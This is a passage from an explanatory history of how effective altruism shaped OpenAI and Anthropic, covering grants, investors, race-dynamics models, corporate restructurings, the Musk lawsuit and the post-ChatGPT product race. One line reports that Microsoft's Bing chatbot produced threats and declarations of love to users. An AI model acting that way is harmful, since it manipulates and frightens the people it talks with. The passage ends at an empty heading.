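Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why this grant was so much bigger than its others in the field, and it gave several reasons:

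- It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.
- AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and in that case OpenAI would probably be far more influential than groups that studied risk without building anything.
- Nobody could plan well more than ten years ahead, so a close relationship with a leading lab was worth more than any single line of research.
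- OpenAI had other sources of money, so it would not come to depend on one donor.

The first of these is the expected-value argument again. Karnofsky had rejected a version of it in 2010, when the Singularity Institute was asking for money. But OpenAI employed some of the best researchers in the field and published results that outsiders could check, which answered part of his earlier objection.

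At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal connections to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These connections mattered because Open Philanthropy had to judge which organisations were leading AI research. It named OpenAI and DeepMind, and said it relied largely on its technical advisers for that view. At least two of those advisers were paid by the organisation that would receive the money. They may well have been right, since few outsiders in 2017 would have named very different organisations. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing facts that critics have quoted ever since, but the conflict of interest remained after it was disclosed.

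Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife had helped start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

### Anthropic's founders and first investors

The competitor was Anthropic, whose founders had been among OpenAI's most important researchers. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* notes that some in Silicon Valley credit Amodei with pioneering GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT. The founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021, and accounts of their reasons differ.

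In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book on OpenAI, Karen Hao (2025) describes a fundamental disagreement between Amodei and Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei believed that Altman had not been open about the terms of a deal with Microsoft, and that he told people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei thought these faults, which might have been familiar in an ordinary executive, were dangerous in someone who might one day control AGI.

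The Amodeis gave a milder account in 2022, saying that a small group who trusted each other had wanted to make a "focused research bet" on systems that are helpful, honest and harmless. Both accounts could be true, since people who distrust their employer have good reason to start again with colleagues they trust. Safety is central to both, and the founders' views on it were close to those of the EA researchers around them. Hao writes that many members of OpenAI's safety group were early followers of EA.

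Anthropic's first investors came largely from effective altruist circles. Tallinn led its first funding round (Anthropic, 2021), which also included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round less than a year later.

| Announced | Raised | Led by | Other investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
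| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Two of his senior colleagues, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | |

Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in the second round, some 70 per cent of everything Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board because he had noticed warning signs. After FTX failed in November 2022, the people winding it up held just under 8 per cent of Anthropic. They sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

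By then Anthropic no longer needed EA money. Conventional investment firms led its 2026 round, which was more than ninety times the size of its first two rounds combined and valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

People from EA organizations also helped govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Altman had thanked in 2015 for reading his drafts, moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and later sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism has been a trustee of the separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

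People have kept moving from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy, and that the company had not announced it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

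### "An outdated term"

Anthropic's leaders say that neither they nor the company is part of EA. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on EA, did not identify with the label, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has repeatedly told interviewers that he is not a member.

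These statements look evasive given the record. The Amodeis began giving to GiveWell in their twenties. Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Askell was the 67th to sign and was formerly married to MacAskill. Daniela is married to Karnofsky. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which is uncommon among technology billionaires.

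The Wired interview annoyed many effective altruists, who said so online. They felt that Anthropic had taken staff and money from the movement and was now embarrassed to be seen with it. One Anthropic employee wrote that he was an effective altruist, knew many more at work, and considered the company far closer to EA than almost any other large firm, though much less close than an EA charity. That seems a fair description. Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer than her first, comparing herself to someone who shares some of a political movement's ideas without belonging to it.

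Anthropic also had a practical motive for keeping its distance from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's fraud had made the label a liability, and by 2026 it was a political liability too. For *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The adviser named both Amodeis in describing what he called "the Anthropic knot", and presented Dario as one of the people who built the EA network. This overstates his role. Amodei was an early donor and adviser, but he founded none of the movement's organisations, and the philosophers who did had never run an AI company.

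### Would the labs exist without effective altruism?

Effective altruists disagree about how large a part they played. On the movement's forum, one participant guessed that EA had made the founding of OpenAI perhaps 5 per cent more likely. Another replied that the figure was over 50 per cent, arguing that OpenAI probably would not have been founded without the fear of AGI that Bostrom, Russell and the Future of Life Institute had spread.

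If OpenAI was certain to exist once those ideas were in circulation, the higher figure, "fifty per cent more likely", would mean that it had a two-in-three chance of existing without them. That does not fit the claim that it probably would not have happened. The writer may have meant a rise of more than 50 percentage points, which would put the chance without them below one in two.

More important, most of the thinkers on that list did their influential work outside EA or before it existed. When challenged, the writer conceded that they had included the older circle around Bostrom and MIRI. The movement has a strong claim to have inspired OpenAI if these people count as effective altruists, but 5 per cent looks about right if only those who used the name count.

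Altman has given the rationalists a good deal of credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but his claims fit what is known about Thiel's introduction to DeepMind and what Altman was reading in 2015.

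One argument against giving effective altruists a large role is that the researchers who developed the technology didn't need a theory of human extinction to do their work. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, a program with many layers that learns from examples. Google hired all three the following year, and Facebook set up a laboratory under Yann LeCun. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in the field.

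This makes it likely that someone would have built powerful AI within a few years of when it appeared. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have existed anyway. Musk and Altman gave Google's dominance as their reason for starting a rival, and it alarmed them because they already believed AI could be catastrophic. Another billionaire might have funded a competitor for commercial reasons, but it would probably have begun as a for-profit company, with different people and promises.

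DeepMind might have found other backers, or Hassabis and Legg might have joined Google's existing AI team. The price Google paid in 2014 shows how quickly their kind of talent became valuable. Thiel's money mattered most in 2010, when hardly anyone else would have considered the idea.

Anthropic is the hardest of the three to imagine without EA, because the movement or its neighbours contributed ideas, money, directors and staff. The money alone was probably not decisive. In the first half of 2022, ordinary investors put $125 million into Cohere, $225 million into Inflection and $65 million into Adept, all young AI companies with well-known researchers. The people who had made GPT-3 could surely have raised similar sums. But they would have had much less than Bankman-Fried's $500 million, and might have taken longer to train a model that could compete with OpenAI's. Without EA, they would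 also have lacked their strongest reason to leave OpenAI, which was a disagreement over safety.

### The argument over the grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI became one of the most disputed in the movement's history. OpenAI was already more than a year old by then, so the grant cannot have created it. Critics argue that the grant helped the lab succeed, and so sped up AI when they wanted the world to have more time to prepare.

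Campos and Schiff describe Moskovitz's 2023 reply. He argued that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, or a little sooner. AI would have advanced at about the same speed, and Open Philanthropy would have had no say in OpenAI's approach to safety. He added that Altman had not been desperate for the money and had meant the offer as a friendly invitation to take part.

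One critic answered that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. A lab with only $30 million has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. For a lab that already has $100 million, another $30 million raises the chance from 63 to 73 per cent. For a lab with $1 billion, it makes almost no difference.

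OpenAI's other donors promised $1 billion but gave a little over $100 million. On these invented odds, the grant would have had a noticeable effect at that level of funding, but almost none if they had paid in full. The analogy also assumes that a lab must have one great success before it can raise more money. A defender of the grant who had sat on the board of another AI start-up said that its investors had kept funding it for years because of a good story and small advances.

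Others tried to weigh the harm against the benefit. One wrote that the grant was an amazingly good trade if it made the AI race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more attentive to alignment. Several people doubted both numbers, and nobody could measure either. People close to Open Philanthropy say that Karnofsky's seat led to improvements, but that they cannot describe any because of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the main benefit, although they can see that OpenAI has grown. Some think that the grant was reasonable and that the real mistake was giving up the seat in 2021, just as OpenAI was becoming powerful.

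Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview. He agreed that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and he valued having taken part in its early decisions.

Effective altruists may have helped OpenAI more through their work than through their money. One participant in the debate guessed that employees with EA motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, and that the $30 million had a tiny effect by comparison. He admitted that his estimate was higher than most. But his view has some support from Hao, who reports that several of the advances that made OpenAI successful began as safety projects, including its research on how models improve with size and a method of training them on people's judgements of their answers.

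## Why did people who feared advanced AI build it, and how did they pay for it?

People who feared advanced AI built it because they expected others to build it anyway, and less carefully. They also thought they had to stay near the front of the field to have any influence. By 2017, keeping up cost more than OpenAI's donors were giving, so OpenAI turned to investors in 2019. Anthropic relied on investors from the start. Both companies adopted rules to keep investors from controlling decisions about safety, but OpenAI later dropped its most unusual one, a limit on how much investors could earn.

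### The argument for building it

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". So he proposed that someone other than Google build AGI first, and suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked. He added that they would obviously support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Musk's lawsuit later made many such messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

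A month later, in June, Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He had publicly asked governments to regulate such work in March, but he now advised holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way.

Anthropic made the argument more fully in a March 2023 essay on AI safety. Its leaders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and were not confident that this would go well. They argued that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study, and somebody has to pay to train them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, and in it called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety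 should be at the frontier.

The argument has four premises, and its supporters usually leave the last one unstated:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one group decides.
2. A developer who takes the dangers seriously will build it more safely than the developers who would otherwise lead.
3. Only a developer near the frontier can study the most capable models and influence what rivals and governments do.
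4. Joining the race does not speed it up so much that the extra danger cancels these benefits.

Google was hiring the best researchers before OpenAI existed, which is good evidence that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway. But the timing also matters. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. If those people could turn a new lab into a serious rival to Google, they could presumably also have slowed progress by working on something else.

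The founders' judgments about who was careful are harder to check, because they were judging their own competitors. DeepMind's founders worried about AI too, but Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Amodei later left OpenAI after losing confidence in Altman, and Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted a leading lab started a competitor.

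The claim about influence is true of only some kinds of influence. Bostrom changed the views of technology leaders with a book. But researchers who want to examine the most capable models need access to them, and the companies decide who gets it.

### When joining lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers shows what the bet depends on. Suppose the existing labs carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a new, careful lab would carry 10 per cent. If the careful lab enters, it has a 30 per cent chance of being in the lead when the dangerous systems arrive. The overall risk becomes:

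0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

Entering therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points. Now suppose that one more competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises both risks by a quarter, to 12.5 and 25 per cent:

0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 25% = 21.25%

The world would then have been safer if the careful lab had stayed out. Entering is worthwhile as long as it raises everyone's risk by less than about 18 per cent, because 20 divided by 17 is about 1.18.

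That margin is much smaller under less favourable assumptions. If the careful lab has only a 10 per cent chance of leading, a 5 per cent increase in everyone's risk cancels the benefit. If it keeps its 30 per cent chance but competition makes it less careful and its own risk rises to 18 per cent, the margin is about 3 per cent. But rivals might copy some of its precautions. If that cuts their risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the margin is about 28 per cent.

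Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and people who are about to start a lab are likely to overrate their own caution.

### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI began, researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford published a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI (*Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

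A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs an extra risk whenever it would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

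*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A higher μ increases safety because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The result changes when teams know more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the team in second place, and its safety equals its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 1, therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When μ is 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

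| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The three researchers were surprised that knowing more about capabilities can make teams take more risks. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. The other patterns have exceptions. For example, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, since a weak and reckless team will rarely win.

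In this model, a careful new lab is just one more team, because every team already understands the danger and wants to avoid it. Competition makes them unsafe anyway. A newcomer would help only if it differed in a way the model leaves out, for instance by refusing to cut corners even when that meant losing. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, so that there would be fewer of them, and building trust between those that remained.

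The model is very simple, and the percentages show only the direction of each effect. It has one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real labs release many AI systems and can learn from their failures. Some precautions also make a product more reliable, and so easier to sell.

### Karnofsky's objection

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Many people who worry about AI think the labs are in this position, and that each would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic six months earlier, rejected that description in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

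Karnofsky thinks too many competitors do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or perhaps do not care about them. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit. He thinks that even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He would still like progress to be slower, and he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

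He puts much of his hope in precautions that rivals can copy. His example came from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and many soon agreed because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He guessed companies had kept about half of those pledges, perhaps more. A frontier lab could likewise develop safety measures so cheap that competitors adopt them. But he said only government rules binding on every company could make the risk really low.

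Karnofsky admitted that his job and marriage made him "not exactly a neutral party", but his argument deserves an answer. A careful lab gains nothing by setting an example of restraint if a rival thinks the danger is imaginary.

But OpenAI's early emails fit the race model better than his account. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI must do whatever it took to hire the best people. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's researchers, and the founders quickly raised salaries by $100,000 each. These people feared AI, and they hurried because of one another. Calls in September 2026 for a slower pace also suggest that some lab leaders would slow down if others did. Zuckerberg, who disagreed with them, is closer to the kind of competitor Karnofsky had in mind.

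### The price of staying in front

OpenAI's founders at first thought talent mattered most. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters were less important. That September, Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, a price a charity could afford.

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had come to think that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. They wanted to go from 600 graphics chips, the processors that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. They expected to increase spending exponentially every year, and guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. In July Greg Brockman, a co-founder, reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at the start but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

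The talks about a for-profit company broke down over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control, though he said this would change quickly. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which Musk feared Hassabis might create. They also told Altman that they could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough, and OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being.

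Effective altruists might have paid to keep OpenAI a non-profit. Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. She added that Altman had mentioned $100 million. This account is second-hand, Karnofsky had not made a firm offer, and Open Philanthropy never gave OpenAI a grant of that size.

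Even $100 million would not have lasted long. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk agreed that nothing else could compete with Google, and left OpenAI's board the next month. Brockman had meanwhile approached potential funders and found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

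### A promise to stop competing

Before it took that money, OpenAI published a Charter of its principles in April 2018. OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity, and that it worried the late stages of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it would typically step in to help once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

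OpenAI's promise is close to what Armstrong and colleagues had recommended, since it would merge two teams at the most dangerous moment. A director or employee who thought that moment had come could cite the promise. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and outsiders have no way to enforce the promise. The promise also depends on trusting a competitor, and the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, started their companies because they lacked that trust. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the promise's conditions.

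The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not include the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter does, but it doesn't specify what would trigger the cooperation.

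### Capped profits and Microsoft

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the existing non-profit, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. In a franker draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI said that it had not managed to raise that much as a non-profit, and had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up its mission.

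The new company had three main safeguards:

- **A cap on profits.** The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive the rest. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore make up to $1 billion.
- **Control by the non-profit's board.** Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.
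- **Priority for the Charter.** Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial interests.

The cap could stop investors from collecting nearly all the wealth that AGI might create, but it could not relieve commercial pressure in the meantime, because a company has to be extraordinarily successful before anyone earns 100 times their money. Later investors negotiated their own limits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was by then in single digits. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not make employees and investors accept the decision, and he was back within days.

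Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its technology but didn't have to, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019. That is almost a hundred times what donors had given the non-profit.

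OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, although Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. The Decoder reported that Microsoft also had a claim to about 49 per cent of the profits. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise again, its negotiations with Microsoft were the main obstacle and took nearly a year.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first planned to separate the business from the non-profit altogether. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed such a change, quoted Altman's 2015 email to argue that he had founded OpenAI to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, while in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

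The restructuring OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 removed the profit cap and kept the non-profit in charge, at least formally. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the terms. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

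Whether the non-profit OpenAI Foundation got a good deal depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion. If the company produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old rules. Its 26 per cent share now gives it $2.6 trillion, plus extra shares it can claim if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But if the company produced only $500 billion, the Foundation might have received nothing under the caps, and now gets $130 billion. The Foundation thus gave up much of the gain from the most extreme success, the outcome OpenAI's founders had designed the cap for. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half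 the company.

The Foundation can appoint and replace all the company's directors at any time, so it could remove a board that ignored safety. Its safety committee, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model. But the people who hold these powers are not very independent of the company. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and only Kolter did not. The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's share price. According to The Fletcher School, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions and predicted that "safety will be prioritized".

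OpenAI also gave up some of its independence from Microsoft. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI declared it had built AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify such a declaration, and that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032, including those built after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, it could buy computing from other companies without offering Microsoft the business first.

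Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the restructuring to the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the removal to the 2024 version, written before OpenAI had settled on its new structure. The Charter still commits OpenAI to "safe and beneficial AGI", so the shorter statement is weak evidence that its priorities changed.

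The new structure helped OpenAI raise much more money, as intended. Tom's Hardware reported that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The amount raised was about 900 times what the non-profit had received from donors. Amazon provided $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank provided $30 billion each. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes AI chips, so much of the money came from companies that profit when AI labs expand.

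### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk made the most serious attempt to reverse these changes when he sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken the terms of a charity and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. The damages he sought would have gone to the non-profit (Ruwitch, 2026).

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. The nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had three years to bring the claim about the charity and two to bring the claim of unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to know much earlier. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted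 the jury's advisory verdict.

The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also did not consider whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Musk told his followers he would appeal, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk should have known was a question of fact. Fortune (2026) quoted her saying that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot".

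The emails had made Musk a less credible defender of the charity, because they showed that in 2017 he had supported a for-profit OpenAI, provided that he controlled it. Musk lost, but no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founding promises bind it. The two attorneys general, who negotiated the 2025 terms and did not block them, are now best placed to enforce those promises.

### Anthropic's trust

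Anthropic never had a non-profit parent or a cap on profits. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can turn down a profitable but dangerous project and defend that choice in court. But the legal form does not oblige them to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose, and they usually have more reason to complain about lost profits.

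Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. The trustees own no shares they could profit from. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors, starting with one of five and rising to a majority as the company grew older and raised more money. The first five trustees included Zachary Robinson and Paul Christiano. The directors the trust later chose included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

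If the trust's directors held a majority on the board, they could replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. The trustees cannot veto a release, and they depend on the company for much of what they know about its models. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case an untested arrangement went wrong, but it leaves the trust unable to hold out against nearly all the investors at once. The trustees have less financial reason to favour growth than the OpenAI Foundation does, but their legal powers are weaker.

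Anthropic needed the same kind of money as OpenAI. In a safety essay in March 2023, it gave the dangers of AI as its reason to be at the frontier. In a pitch to investors that leaked the next month, it gave a commercial reason for the same strategy, predicting that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. Neither got a board seat, but Anthropic rents its computers from both.

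In another leaked message, Amodei told employees in July 2025 that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states. He disliked the idea of enriching dictators, but he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

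## What did ChatGPT change?

ChatGPT led AI research labs to start competing for customers. It also gave governments a reason to listen to warnings about AI that few people outside the field had taken seriously. Between its release on 30 November 2022 and the end of 2023, the leading companies rushed to release rival products, while several of their chief executives said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity and asked for regulation.

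### A quiet launch

OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. The technology was not very new, since ChatGPT was closely related to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. But people could now ask follow-up questions in a conversation.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to become popular so quickly. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that some of the company's safety employees did not know it had happened. Other employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

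By January 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to the think tank ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The UBS figure is an outside estimate based on web traffic, but ChatGPT had enough users to overload OpenAI's servers often.

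In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, a University of California, Los Angeles researcher who studies the AI safety community, calls ChatGPT's release a marketing stunt. It worked as marketing, but the low bets suggest that OpenAI did not foresee the result.

### The rivals respond

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly because false or offensive answers could damage the company's reputation. On 21 December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", though Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he had not issued one himself. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and a scheme to speed up ethics reviews of its products. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts this behaviour.

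Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. On 7 February it added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day, and told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

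Microsoft's haste caused problems too. Within days, users published conversations in which the Bing chatbot produced threats and declarations of love. Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, then began relaxing the limit the following week.

On 24 February, Facebook's parent company, Meta, offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the models' weights online. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, whereas it can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers. In July Meta released Llama 2 free for research and most commercial uses.

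OpenAI released its more powerful GPT-4 model on 14 March, and Anthropic released Claude the same day. In a safety essay that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It was willing to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore gave up a chance to be first and did not start the product race. But it stopped holding back soon after a competitor went ahead, as critics of the "careful lab" strategy would have predicted.

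On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for more independence from Google but had failed to get it by 2021. The merger made them responsible for the models behind Google's products.

Musk also started an AI company. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, then became the most famous supporter of a pause in AI development before announcing xAI publicly on 12 July. The company released a chatbot, Grok, in November.

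### The pause letter

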